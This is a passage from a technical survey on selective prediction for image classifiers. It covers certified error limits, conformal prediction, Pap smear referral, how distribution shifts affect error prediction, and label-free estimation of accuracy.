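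The 250-image results depended heavily on luck. The MSP's threshold accepted 178 calibration images with no errors, just above the required 171. With one error, it would have needed 220. On the test set, 0.65% of the images it accepted were misclassified. At that rate, a sample of 178 would be error-free only about 31% of the time, so the MSP could easily have failed too. The other two scores had higher test error rates at 70% coverage. Their chances of an error-free sample of that size would be about 6% for all three signals and 2% for distance, so their failure is much less surprising.

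The accepted error rates are well below the limit because the bounds are conservative. With 1,000 images, the entropy threshold accepted 846, of which 15 (1.8%) were misclassified. The corrected bound was 4.0%, compared with about 2.7% if the researcher had chosen this one threshold in advance. The bounds are also conservative at a 10% limit, where the certified entropy rule accepted only 94.0% of test images, even though accepting all of them would have given an error rate of 7.08%.

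*ShiftGuard* did not test any distribution shift, despite its name. It also used only one training run, and its bootstrap accounts for variation in the test images but not in training. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how the scores would compare on another classifier.

### What a certificate guarantees

The 5% limit applies to the average over all accepted inputs from the distribution that supplied the calibration images, not to any single image. A certified system may therefore accept a prediction that is almost certainly wrong, provided enough of the others are right. The certificate also does not cover inputs from a different distribution.

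The average can hide an unsafe group. If 90% of accepted images are from daytime with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are from night with an error rate of 30%, the overall rate is 4.8% and the system meets the limit. Certifying each group separately would reveal the problem, but it takes many more labels. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many for a 10% limit at 95% confidence:

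| Groups | True accepted error rate | Accepted examples needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

With these numbers, each group has an 80% chance of getting a certificate. The gap between the true error rate and the limit matters far more than the number of groups, so a builder with few labels should choose a threshold that makes that gap wide.

The 95% confidence means that the procedure issues a false certificate for at most 5% of calibration samples. Samples that produce no certificate count as successes, so the share of false certificates among those issued can be much higher. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure issued a certificate for only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those certificates were false. The procedure was still valid because it issued so few certificates. When a certificate was false, the error rate on accepted inputs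 typically exceeded the limit by only about 4% to 12% of the limit. In another simulation, a better score led to certificates for 56% of samples, and only 0.3% of those certificates were false. A certificate is therefore more trustworthy when the procedure was likely to issue one.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of rejecting an uncertain input. It guarantees that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 95%, if the calibration images and new images come from the same distribution.

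In the simplest version, the builder records the softmax output for the true class of each calibration image. With 99 images and a 95% target, the cut-off is the fifth-lowest of these outputs. For a new image, the set contains every class whose output is at least the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.20 and the outputs are 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "fox" and 0.09 for "dog", the set is "cat" and "fox".

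A larger set usually signals a harder input, so it is tempting to accept predictions whose set contains one label and reject the rest. But the 95% guarantee covers all inputs together. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 images get a one-label set, which is wrong 40 times, and the other 500 get a two-label set, which misses the true label 10 times. The sets contain the true label 95% of the time, as promised, but the accepted error rate is 40 in 500, or 8%. Anyone who uses set size to reject inputs has to measure or certify the accepted error rate separately. (Conformal prediction researchers use "coverage" for the share of sets that contain the true label, not for the share of predictions accepted.)

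Other conformal methods combine the two goals. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) first selects which inputs to accept and then controls the risk on those. Conformal risk control extends the conformal guarantee from missed labels to other kinds of loss. It normally requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold increases, but the error rate on accepted inputs can go up or down. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to this case, with a bound that depends on how often the running error rate crosses a narrow band around the limit.

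Conformal selection is closer to error prediction, because it limits the expected share of errors among the predictions accepted from a batch. It compares each new score with the scores of calibration predictions that were wrong, so it needs enough of these errors. Balaji shows that with 25 errors and a 10% limit, the method must accept at least 38.5% of the batch or nothing at all. A more accurate classifier makes fewer errors on the same number of calibration images, which raises this minimum.

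### Referring Pap smears to a specialist

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* tested rejection in cervical screening, where a classifier could clear some images and refer the rest to a specialist. The researchers used the Herlev dataset of 917 single-cell images, 675 of them abnormal. They compared Swin-Tiny alone with an ensemble of Swin-Tiny and a second small network. Five-fold cross-validation gave each image one test prediction. The confidence score was the MSP after temperature scaling.

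| Result | Swin-Tiny | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Error rate at full coverage | 3.38% | 2.73% |
| Abnormal cells labelled normal | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells labelled abnormal | 21 | 11 |

The ensemble could accept nearly four times as many predictions before making an error, but this comparison is fragile because the coverage before the first error depends on a single image in each case. The ensemble's lower AURC is better evidence. The average fell from 0.0045 to 0.0022, and the ensemble's value was lower in all five folds.

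The researchers do not present 72.8% as a validated operating point. They chose it by finding the first error, so the error rate among accepted inputs was bound to be zero. If all the predictions had come from one classifier, a Bonferroni correction for 917 possible thresholds would give an upper bound on that rate of about 1.5% at 95% confidence. But the predictions came from five separately trained versions with different temperatures, so this bound doesn't apply to any one system.

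The ensemble also missed more abnormal cells, which is the more serious mistake in screening. At full coverage, it is the worse choice if a missed abnormality is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. AURC doesn't show this because it counts both errors equally. A screening programme could use a stricter threshold for "normal" predictions, as in the tumour example above. It would first need to recalibrate the ensemble, whose ECE was 0.034 compared with 0.025 for Swin-Tiny, or choose both thresholds by the total harm that results on labelled images.

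Those images would have to come from the programme itself, because about 74% of the Herlev cells are abnormal, while most cells in screening are normal. If 5% of cells were abnormal and the ensemble's error rate on each class stayed the same, its overall error rate would rise from 2.7% to 4.4%, and nearly all of its errors would be false alarms. A threshold that meets a limit on Herlev could therefore fail to meet it in the clinic, even if the classifier's accuracy on each kind of cell were the same in both places.

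## How image corruptions and other shifts change errors and their prediction

When the Pap smear ensemble moves from Herlev to a clinic, the mix of normal and abnormal cells changes. The images can change too, for example when a lens fogs up, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a wildlife camera is moved to a different forest. Any difference like these between the validation data and the data in use is a distribution shift.

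A shift can affect an error predictor in three ways. The classifier may make more errors, the confidence score may rank those errors less well, and the scores may all drift up or down, so that a fixed threshold accepts more or fewer inputs than intended. Resetting the threshold corrects for the drift, but it doesn't restore the classifier's accuracy or the score's ranking of errors.

### ImageNet-C and its CIFAR versions

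Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used test of classifiers on degraded images. They applied 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities, which gives 75 degraded copies of every image:

- The noise corruptions are Gaussian noise, as in low light, shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
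- The blur corruptions imitate a lens out of focus, frosted glass, a moving camera and a fast zoom.
- The weather corruptions are snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- The digital corruptions are changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Some corruptions vary between images at the same severity, such as fog, where every image has its own fog cloud. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a noisy image also has slight compression damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a small-image version, CIFAR-10-C, in the same way, and other researchers use a CIFAR-100 version.

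The corrupted images keep their original labels, which assumes that the object is still recognisable. Where heavy noise has hidden the object, the image no longer determines the label, and no confidence score can separate lucky guesses from wrong ones.

ImageNet-C results often appear as a corruption error, which compares a classifier with AlexNet, an early CNN:

corruption error = (sum of the classifier's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

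A ResNet-50 trained only on clean images made 89% as many errors as AlexNet on images corrupted by a frosted-glass effect, and 57% as many on images with changed brightness. This ratio, called the corruption error, averaged 76.7% over the 15 corruptions. On clean images the ResNet-50 made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so corruption removed much of its advantage.

The benchmark gives every corruption and severity equal weight, but they don't occur equally often where a camera is used. If a road camera's classifier has an error rate of 40% in fog and 5% otherwise, and there is fog 2% of the time, its overall error rate is 5.7%. The benchmark average would be a poor forecast for this camera. A builder can instead weight the results for each corruption by how often it occurs locally.

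Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in their benchmark, citing earlier work in which fine-tuning on one kind of blur did not help with other kinds. Good results on familiar corruptions may therefore not carry over to new ones. Error predictors have the same problem. Kalita and Singh found that their consistency score's gain on noisy images did not transfer. Adversarial inputs are a separate, worst-case problem because an attacker chooses the change to defeat a particular classifier and can also target its confidence score.

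### Three effects on one rule

Suppose a rule flags 80% of a classifier's errors and 10% of its correct predictions, and the user accepts everything else. The classifier gets 5% of clean images wrong. Out of 1,000 predictions on clean images, the user accepts 10 of the 50 errors and 855 of the 950 correct predictions, so 10 of the 865 accepted predictions, or 1.2%, are wrong.

Now suppose a shift raises the error rate from 5% to 40%, but the rule still flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct predictions. Out of 1,000 predictions, the user accepts 80 of the 400 errors and 540 of the 600 correct predictions, so the accepted error rate is 80/620, or 12.9%. This rate rises because there are eight times as many errors, even though the rule separates errors from correct predictions exactly as well as before.

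The general relation is simplest in odds, meaning the number of errors per correct prediction:

odds of error among accepted predictions = overall odds of error × (share of errors accepted / share of correct predictions accepted)

For this rule, the last factor is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, whatever the overall error rate. If the user must keep the error rate among accepted inputs below 5%, the overall error rate can rise from 5% to about 19% before the limit is exceeded, as long as the two flagged shares don't change.

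In practice they usually do change. The table adds the other two effects to the same rule.

| Case | Overall error rate | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 5% | 80% | 10% | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| More errors | 40% | 80% | 10% | 62.0% | 12.9% |
| More errors, worse ranking | 40% | 60% | 10% | 70.0% | 22.9% |
| More errors, higher scores | 40% | 65% | 4% | 71.6% | 19.6% |
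| More errors, lower scores | 40% | 91% | 22% | 50.4% | 7.1% |

If the scores of correct and wrong predictions form two bell curves of equal width, the error AUROC is about 0.93 in every row except the third, where it is 0.86. In the last two rows, the ranking is unchanged and only the threshold has moved. Moving it back would give the same 12.9% as in the second row.

To get the error rate back to 1.2% with the same two bell curves, the user would have to raise the threshold until only about 21% of predictions were accepted. With the worse ranking, coverage would fall to about 4%. A drop in AUROC that looks moderate can therefore make a strict error limit unworkable.

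A user who fixes the coverage instead of the threshold avoids the drift but can let through more errors. At an error rate of 40%, only 60% of predictions are right, so accepting 80% of them means accepting errors on at least 20% of all inputs. At least 25% of the accepted predictions are then wrong, even with a perfect ordering. A fixed threshold would instead send more predictions to the reviewers. In the example, the share of flagged predictions rises from 13.5% to 38%, which may be more than a clinic with a fixed number of radiologists can handle.

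### Why pooled results can mislead

Testers sometimes compute a single error AUROC on a test set that mixes clean and corrupted images. This can make a useless score look good. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 clean images and 400 of 1,000 foggy images wrong, and every clean image has a confidence of 0.9 and every foggy image 0.5. Within each group all the scores tie, so the error AUROC is 0.5. On the combined set it is 0.75, because most correct predictions are on clean images and most errors are on foggy ones.

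Pooling clean and corrupted images can also lower the error AUROC. Suppose that correct predictions score 0.80 and errors 0.60 on clean images, while correct predictions score 0.95 and errors 0.85 on foggy images. The ranking is perfect within each group, but every foggy error scores higher than every correct prediction on a clean image, and the pooled error AUROC is 0.46, worse than guessing.

Both results follow from how the pairs are made up. A pooled error AUROC is a weighted average over four kinds of pairs, because the correct prediction and the error can each come from either group:

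pooled error AUROC = Σ (share of correct predictions in group i) × (share of errors in group j) × (chance that a correct prediction from i outranks an error from j)

How a score ranks pairs that cross between groups depends on how the scores of one group compare with those of the other, which the separate results don't show. The pooled error AUROC also depends on the proportion of foggy images. If only 100 of 2,000 images were foggy, with the same error rates, the score that detects only fog would have a pooled value of 0.63 instead of 0.75.

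Pooling is useful when a user applies one threshold to all images, because the scores must then be comparable between clear and foggy days. A pooled test measures this if it mixes the two in the right proportions. To find out why a result changed, the tester also needs each group's accuracy and error AUROC, and the shares of each group's errors and correct predictions that pass the threshold.

### FD-Shifts and the first broad comparison

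Before 2022, researchers tested confidence scores mostly on data like the training data. Jaeger and colleagues name a few exceptions, including a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues that used image corruptions. FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, covers several kinds of shift.

Jaeger and colleagues used six datasets and two kinds of network, a modest CNN and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they tested on images with the 15 standard corruptions at five severities. Other tests used unfamiliar varieties of a known class, images from new places, and classes that the classifier never learned. They trained most combinations five times and averaged the results. For corruptions, they also averaged over the five severities.

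The results below are for the MSP. The first value in each cell is for clean images and the second for corrupted ones. The last column is derived from the accuracies and error AUROCs.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Error AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | Rise in AUGRC due to extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 94.3%, 72.8% | 0.937, 0.865 | 5.62, 93.0 | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 98.8%, 93.2% | 0.949, 0.928 | 0.95, 9.77 | 79% |
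| CIFAR-100, transformer | 91.6%, 77.0% | 0.903, 0.873 | 14.2, 69.0 | 86% |

Corrupting the CIFAR-10 images raised the CNN's AURC more than sixteenfold, mostly because the CNN made more errors, so the rise does not show that the MSP had stopped working. AUGRC depends only on accuracy and error AUROC, so it can be calculated for a classifier whose accuracy falls but whose ranking stays the same. The CNN's AUGRC rose from about 0.005 on clean images to 0.064 on corrupted ones. With the lower accuracy and the original error AUROC, it would have been 0.049. The extra errors alone therefore explain 76% of the rise in AUGRC, and the worse ranking of that larger number of errors explains the rest.

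Worse ranking accounts for more of the damage when measured by AURC, because AURC gives confident errors more weight. Even with a perfect ordering, the CNN's AURC × 1,000 would have risen from 1.7 to 40.9. On clean images, its E-AURC was 7% of the value for random scores. If it had stayed at 7%, AURC × 1,000 would have risen to about 57, an increase equal to 59% of the actual rise. The share for the transformer is 71%. All these shares are approximate because the calculation uses the average accuracy for each of the five severities.

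The transformer lost less accuracy than the CNN, and its ranking of errors hardly got worse. But it was also larger and was pretrained on far more images, so the comparison doesn't show whether architecture, size or pretraining data made it more robust.

The CNN's expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.03 on clean images to 0.16 on corrupted ones. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so the mean maximum softmax probability (MSP) fell from at least about 91% to at most about 89%. This drop helps because a fixed threshold then rejects more predictions. If the CNN was overconfident, as such networks often are, its confidence fell by much less than its accuracy.

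Jaeger and colleagues tested how image corruptions affect a certified threshold. They used ConfidNet scores on CIFAR-100 and the search procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv, with a limit of 15% on the error rate among accepted images. On clean test images, the error rate stayed within the limit or exceeded it by a negligible amount. As the corruptions became more severe, the guarantees failed one after another, in the order of their confidence levels. The researchers suggest that a stricter confidence level might offset some of an expected shift. It does so only by leaving a wider margin, because the confidence level accounts for an unlucky calibration sample and not for corruptions such as fog or noise.

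### Whether the best score on clean images remains the best

In FD-Shifts, no competing score beat the softmax baselines, which include the MSP, across the full range of tests. Methods that learned a confidence score often did poorly on more complex datasets. But one of them, ConfidNet, did slightly better than the MSP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Its error AUROC was 0.878, compared with 0.865 for the MSP at the same accuracy, and its AURC was lower. Its small advantage on clean images therefore persisted under corruption, at least on this dataset.

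Monte Carlo dropout gave less consistent results. With the CNN, it reduced AURC × 1,000 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 93.0 to 81.4, partly by raising accuracy from 72.8% to 75.0%. With the transformer, its AURC × 1,000 was slightly lower than the plain MSP's on clean images (0.86 against 0.95) but nearly twice as high on corrupted ones (18.2 against 9.77).

Dropout may not be what made the transformer fragile, because the training also differed. Jaeger and colleagues chose each method's learning rate by its AURC on clean validation images, and the rate for the CIFAR-10 transformer with dropout was about 33 times that of the transformer without it. Fine-tuning at a high rate may have erased more of what the network had learned in pretraining. Whatever the cause, a choice that looked slightly better on clean data led to a much worse system under corruption, so a builder who expects a shift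 should include shifted images when choosing between candidates.

### Corruptions on ImageNet in 2026

The effect is milder on ImageNet. Shin and Kim measured the MSP on the five ImageNet networks they used to test CANARY and on two CIFAR-100 networks. The table shows the MSP's error AUROC on clean images and its average within each group of corruptions.

| Network | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
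|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.860 | 0.855 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.876 | 0.852 | 0.828 | 0.849 | 0.845 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.861 | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.820 | 0.829 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.849 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ImageNet | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.830 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.875 | 0.710 | 0.786 | 0.832 | 0.818 |
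| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.675 | 0.781 | 0.841 | 0.824 |

For ViT-B/16, the error AUROC fell from 0.878 on clean images to an average of 0.854 over all 77 shifted sets. Its average AUGRC implies an error rate of roughly 36% on the shifted images, compared with 15.5% on clean ones. On these figures, the extra errors account for about nine tenths of the rise in AUGRC. A user who kept the same threshold would see many more errors get through, and worse ranking would not be the cause of most of them.

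The kind of corruption mattered much more on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. Noise barely affected the ranking on EfficientNet-B4 but lowered the WideResNet's error AUROC by 0.21. The ImageNet networks used larger images, and several had extra pretraining data, so the cause could be the images, the training or both. A result for noise on CIFAR images is therefore a poor guide to its effect on full-sized photographs.

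Shin and Kim don't break down the MSP's results by severity, and these averages over five severities could hide a sharp loss at the highest one. A builder whose cameras sometimes produce very poor images should measure the MSP's performance on such images separately.

### Natural shifts

Besides corruptions, which alter the image but not the scene, FD-Shifts includes three datasets in which the subjects or places change. In BREEDS, the classifier is trained on some varieties of each broad category and tested on others. Camelyon17 contains tissue scans, and the shifted ones come from a hospital absent from the training data. iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras, and the shifted ones come from new locations. The MSP values are again those before and after the shift.

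| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Error AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | Rise in AUGRC due to extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, CNN | 92.7%, 63.6% | 0.938, 0.780 | 8.19, 175 | 67% |
| BREEDS, transformer | 97.9%, 75.9% | 0.943, 0.782 | 1.89, 105 | 56% |
| Camelyon17, CNN | 94.0%, 73.9% | 0.892, 0.712 | 10.1, 143 | 58% |
| Camelyon17, transformer | 99.6%, 83.4% | 0.981, 0.786 | 0.09, 62.5 | 38% |
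| iWildCam, CNN | 76.2%, 73.2% | 0.891, 0.903 | 62.3, 69.5 | not applicable |
| iWildCam, transformer | 72.8%, 74.0% | 0.865, 0.890 | 86.1, 70.6 | not applicable |

Worse ranking caused much more of the damage on BREEDS and Camelyon17 than under corruption. The CNNs for corrupted CIFAR-10 and shifted Camelyon17 had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 73.9%, but their error AUROCs were 0.865 and 0.712. The tasks differ, and the tissue classifier's error AUROC was lower before the shift, but it also fell further.

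Noise and blur may remove evidence, which tends to reduce the classifier's confidence. An unfamiliar breed or a different tissue stain can leave the evidence clear but make it point to the wrong class. The classifier is then confident and wrong, and any score based on the logits would not help much in predicting the error.

The wildlife cameras are an exception. Ranking improved for both networks at the new locations, and so did the transformer's accuracy. A new location doesn't necessarily make the task harder, and a builder can't tell from a shift's description alone whether it will hurt performance.

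The ImageNet results show a similar contrast between corruptions and some natural changes. The table lists error AUROCs for the MSP on hard photographs (ImageNet-A), everyday objects (ObjectNet), and drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R). For ImageNet-R, it also lists error AUROCs for fDBD, the score based on decision boundaries.

| Network | Clean, MSP | ImageNet-A, MSP | ObjectNet, MSP | ImageNet-R, MSP | ImageNet-R, fDBD |
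|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.684 | 0.822 | 0.827 | 0.856 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.554 | 0.810 | 0.824 | 0.837 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.669 | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.853 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.698 | 0.818 | 0.837 | 0.868 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.624 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.851 |

The values on ImageNet-A are very low partly because its photographs were chosen because classifiers got them wrong. Such a set will contain an unusual number of confident errors, so it is closer to a stress test than to a sample of ordinary photographs. ObjectNet is a better guide to ordinary use, and the MSP's value fell by between 0.046 and 0.067 there.

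On ImageNet-R, fDBD beat the MSP with all five networks, by 0.013 to 0.038, and it also beat CANARY. On corruptions it did worse than the MSP with every network and in every group, by 0.007 to 0.043. Shin and Kim's overall averages don't show this reversal, because 75 of the 77 sets are corruptions and ImageNet-R makes up just over 1% of the total. fDBD is worth trying for someone who expects drawings or product illustrations, even though it did worse than the MSP on average.

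E-AURC depends on accuracy, which is a serious problem on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 had a better (lower) E-AURC than ViT-B/16 on this set, 0.130 against 0.236, but a much worse error AUROC, 0.554 against 0.684. For random scores, E-AURC equals −acc × ln(acc), which peaks at an accuracy of about 37% and falls to zero as accuracy does. A classifier that gets nearly everything wrong therefore has a small E-AURC, however bad its ranking. Since a shift changes accuracy, differences in E-AURC before and after it don't measure the change in ranking.

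Rabanser and Papernot list shift among the causes of the selective classification gap and recommend addressing it with domain adaptation or importance weighting. Domain adaptation adjusts the classifier to the new data. Importance weighting gives more influence to training examples that resemble the new data, so the training set must contain such examples. A builder with some labelled images from the new setting can also measure the gap there directly.

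### Unusual inputs and errors

One response to shift is to reject every input that looks unlike the training data. Researchers test this by giving each test image an outlier label, which marks whether it comes from a different source from the training data. Jaeger and colleagues object that this label doesn't depend on whether the classifier is right. A method scored against it gets credit for rejecting a foggy photograph that the classifier labels correctly, and for keeping a clear one that it gets wrong. The label is also arbitrary for gradual changes, since there is no clear density of fog at which a photograph becomes an outlier.

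In the earlier mixture of 1,000 clean and 1,000 foggy images, rejecting every foggy image with a perfect fog detector removes 400 of the 450 errors, but also 600 correct predictions. The 50 errors on clean images remain, so the accepted error rate is 5% at 50% coverage. The rule that flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct predictions would give an accepted error rate of 6.1% at 74% coverage, and would reject only 155 correct predictions. If the fog were so light that the classifier made only 80 errors on the foggy images, the detector would reject 920 correct predictions along with those errors.

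The case for outlier detection is stronger when the new images belong to none of the classifier's classes. A classifier for ten kinds of object must be wrong about an eleventh, so an unusual input and an error are then the same thing. These are error AUROCs for the vision transformers in FD-Shifts:

| Test | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.949 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.928 | 0.861 |
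| BREEDS, unfamiliar varieties | 0.782 | 0.634 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier shown CIFAR-100 images | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier shown TinyImageNet images | 0.953 | 0.983 |

In the last two tests, Jaeger and colleagues leave out the classifier's errors on familiar classes, so the score only has to separate correct predictions from images of unknown classes. The Mahalanobis distance was better than the MSP in those tests, but clearly worse in the first three, where every image had a valid label. It did worst on the unfamiliar varieties in BREEDS, although that is the kind of shift for which someone might choose a distance score.

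Combining the two signals can also make error prediction worse. Shin and Kim tested a published rule that multiplies a confidence score by a measure of how typical the input's features are. When applied to the MSP on shifted ImageNet images, the rule lowered the error AUROC by 5.6 to 10.6 percentage points on all four networks tested. The typicality measure did not depend on the predicted class, so the combined score ranked many correct predictions on unusual images below errors on typical ones.

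An application that may receive both images of unknown classes and degraded images of known ones may need two checks, an outlier detector for the first and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for the second, each with its own threshold. The builder should test both checks on each kind of image separately, because in a mixed test set the outlier detector will look better if many images come from unknown classes, and the MSP will look better if many are degraded.

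## Estimating the error rate on new data without labels

After the data shifts, a builder can often collect thousands of new unlabelled images in a day. Several methods use such images to estimate the classifier's new error rate. Success at this doesn't imply success at predicting which images the classifier gets wrong, or vice versa.

Two invented classifiers show that error AUROC doesn't determine how well average confidence estimates the error rate. The first, from the discussion of calibration, is 90% accurate and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9. Its average confidence gives the exact error rate, although its error AUROC is only 0.5. The second is right on 70% of the images and gives every correct prediction a higher confidence than every error, so its error AUROC is 1. But all its confidences are above 0.98, so their average overestimates its accuracy by at least 28 percentage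 points.

A user of the 70% classifier knows that the errors are at the bottom of the ranking, but not where they stop. If the user learned that the error rate was 30%, they could reject the lowest-ranked 30% of predictions and remove every error. For the 90% classifier, knowing the error rate doesn't help identify which images it got wrong.

An error predictor that gave the true probability of error for each new input would also give the error rate, which is the average of those probabilities. But the average can be right even when the individual probabilities are wrong, because overestimates for some inputs can cancel underestimates for others. Most methods for estimating the error rate rely on this cancellation.

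### Estimates from confidence scores

Suppose a classifier has a mean MSP of 0.96 on 1,000 validation images and gets 80 of them wrong. On 1,000 new images, its mean MSP is 0.88. It gets 230 of these wrong, but the user doesn't know this.

The average confidence method uses the mean MSP as its estimate of accuracy, which gives an estimated error rate of 12%. This estimate is right if the classifier is calibrated on the new images, but calibrating it on validation images doesn't ensure that. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that classifiers tend to become overconfident under distribution shift, so average confidence usually overestimates their accuracy.

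Difference of confidences corrects for the gap between confidence and accuracy on the validation images. The mean MSP there was 0.96 and the accuracy 0.92, so the method subtracts 0.04 from the mean MSP of 0.88 on the new images. This gives an estimated accuracy of 0.84, or an error rate of 16%. The method assumes that the gap stays the same after the shift.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts low scores instead of averaging them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced it. The steps are:

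1. Count the errors on the validation images, here 80.
2. Set a threshold so that the same number of validation scores fall below it.
3. Count the new images whose scores fall below that threshold, say 230.
4. Report their share, 23%, as the error rate.

In this example the estimate is exactly right. But the 230 images below the threshold need not be the 230 errors:

| New images | Wrong | Right | Total |
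|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 120 | 110 | 230 |
| Above the threshold | 110 | 660 | 770 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The 110 correct predictions below the threshold offset the 110 errors above it. A user who treated every prediction below the threshold as an error would be wrong about 110 of the 230 images, and 14.3% of the predictions above it would still be errors.

ATC's estimate is exact whenever these two off-diagonal counts are equal. The threshold makes them equal on the validation images, and the estimate relies on their staying equal on new ones. Suppose 80% of the validation images are clear and 20% are foggy. The classifier gets 2% of the clear images wrong, and 4% of them score below the threshold. For the foggy images, these figures are 32% and 24%. Overall, the error rate and the share of scores below the threshold are both 8%. If fog then covers 60% of the new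 images and nothing else changes, the error rate is 20%, but ATC estimates 16%. The estimate would have stayed right if the error rate had matched the share of scores below the threshold within each group as well as overall.

Garg and colleagues studied ATC in a simple two-class problem with one reliable feature and one misleading one. They proved that the threshold remains correct when the shift changes only how often the misleading feature points to the right class. But if the shift narrows the range of the reliable feature, ATC can overestimate the accuracy.

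### Disagreement between trained copies

Another approach is to train a second copy of the classifier on the same data with a different random seed, then estimate the error rate as the share of new images on which the two copies disagree. Garg and colleagues note that this doubles the training computation and that the theory behind it requires calibration on the new data.

Zang and colleagues point out that disagreement misses every image on which both copies give the same wrong label. Suppose each copy makes 230 errors, and the two always give the same wrong label when both are wrong. If they share 150 errors, each has 80 of its own, so they disagree on 160 images and the estimate is 16%, when the true error rate is 23%. The estimate would be right only if they shared exactly half of their errors. Networks with similar training share many errors, as the first section showed, so there is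 a real risk that the estimate will be too low.

### Reported errors on corrupted images

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on a DenseNet-121 (a CNN) after temperature scaling on validation data. The table shows the average distance between the estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The ATC column uses the MSP as its score. The last row comes from Living-17, one of the BREEDS datasets.

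| New images | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.91 | 11.08 | 6.55 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 13.10 | 10.14 | 9.85 | 4.75 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.51 | 7.90 | 6.32 | 2.53 |
| Living-17, unfamiliar varieties | 26.11 | 25.73 | 23.53 | 14.49 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but its estimates were off by more than three times as much on unfamiliar varieties as on corrupted CIFAR images. Confident errors by the classifier could explain this difference, as they could the MSP's poor ranking on BREEDS in the previous section.

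The choice of score also matters. When ATC used entropy instead of the MSP, temperature scaling raised its error on corrupted ImageNet images from 2.61 to 4.89 points, although scaling improved most of the other results.

Labelled examples of one shift don't reliably correct the estimates for another. Garg and colleagues fitted a correction for difference of confidences using labelled shifts with familiar varieties from Living-17. On unfamiliar varieties, the correction reduced the average error of the estimates from 24.41 to 13.26 points, but ATC's average error was 10.22 points without any correction.

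### Agreement-on-the-line

The methods so far give no warning when their assumptions fail. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, proposed one that comes with a partial check. It builds on an earlier finding that, for many shifts, the accuracies of different classifiers before and after the shift lie close to a straight line. The fit is best after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so it can reveal the line:

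1. Collect several networks and measure each one's accuracy on labelled validation images.
2. For every pair, measure how often the two networks give the same label on the validation images, and how often they do so on the new ones.
3. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(validation agreement) + b.
4. Put a network's validation accuracy into the same formula to estimate its accuracy on the new images.

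For fog on CIFAR-10, the published agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 92% validation accuracy has a probit value of 1.405. The line converts this to 0.983, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 83.7%. The line fitted to the true accuracies, which requires labels, gives 82.7%.

This simple version uses the new images only to find the line. A refined version also uses how often each network agrees with the others on those images. It estimates the average probit accuracy of each pair of networks, then finds the individual accuracies that best fit all the pairs, which requires at least three networks. The table compares the refined version with the other methods by average error in percentage points.

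| New images | Agreement line | ATC | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 4.47 | 3.93 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | 1.32 | 1.31 | 5.94 | 5.49 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation | 0.41 | 0.69 | 2.03 | 1.51 | 4.14 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 | 13.57 | 6.79 |
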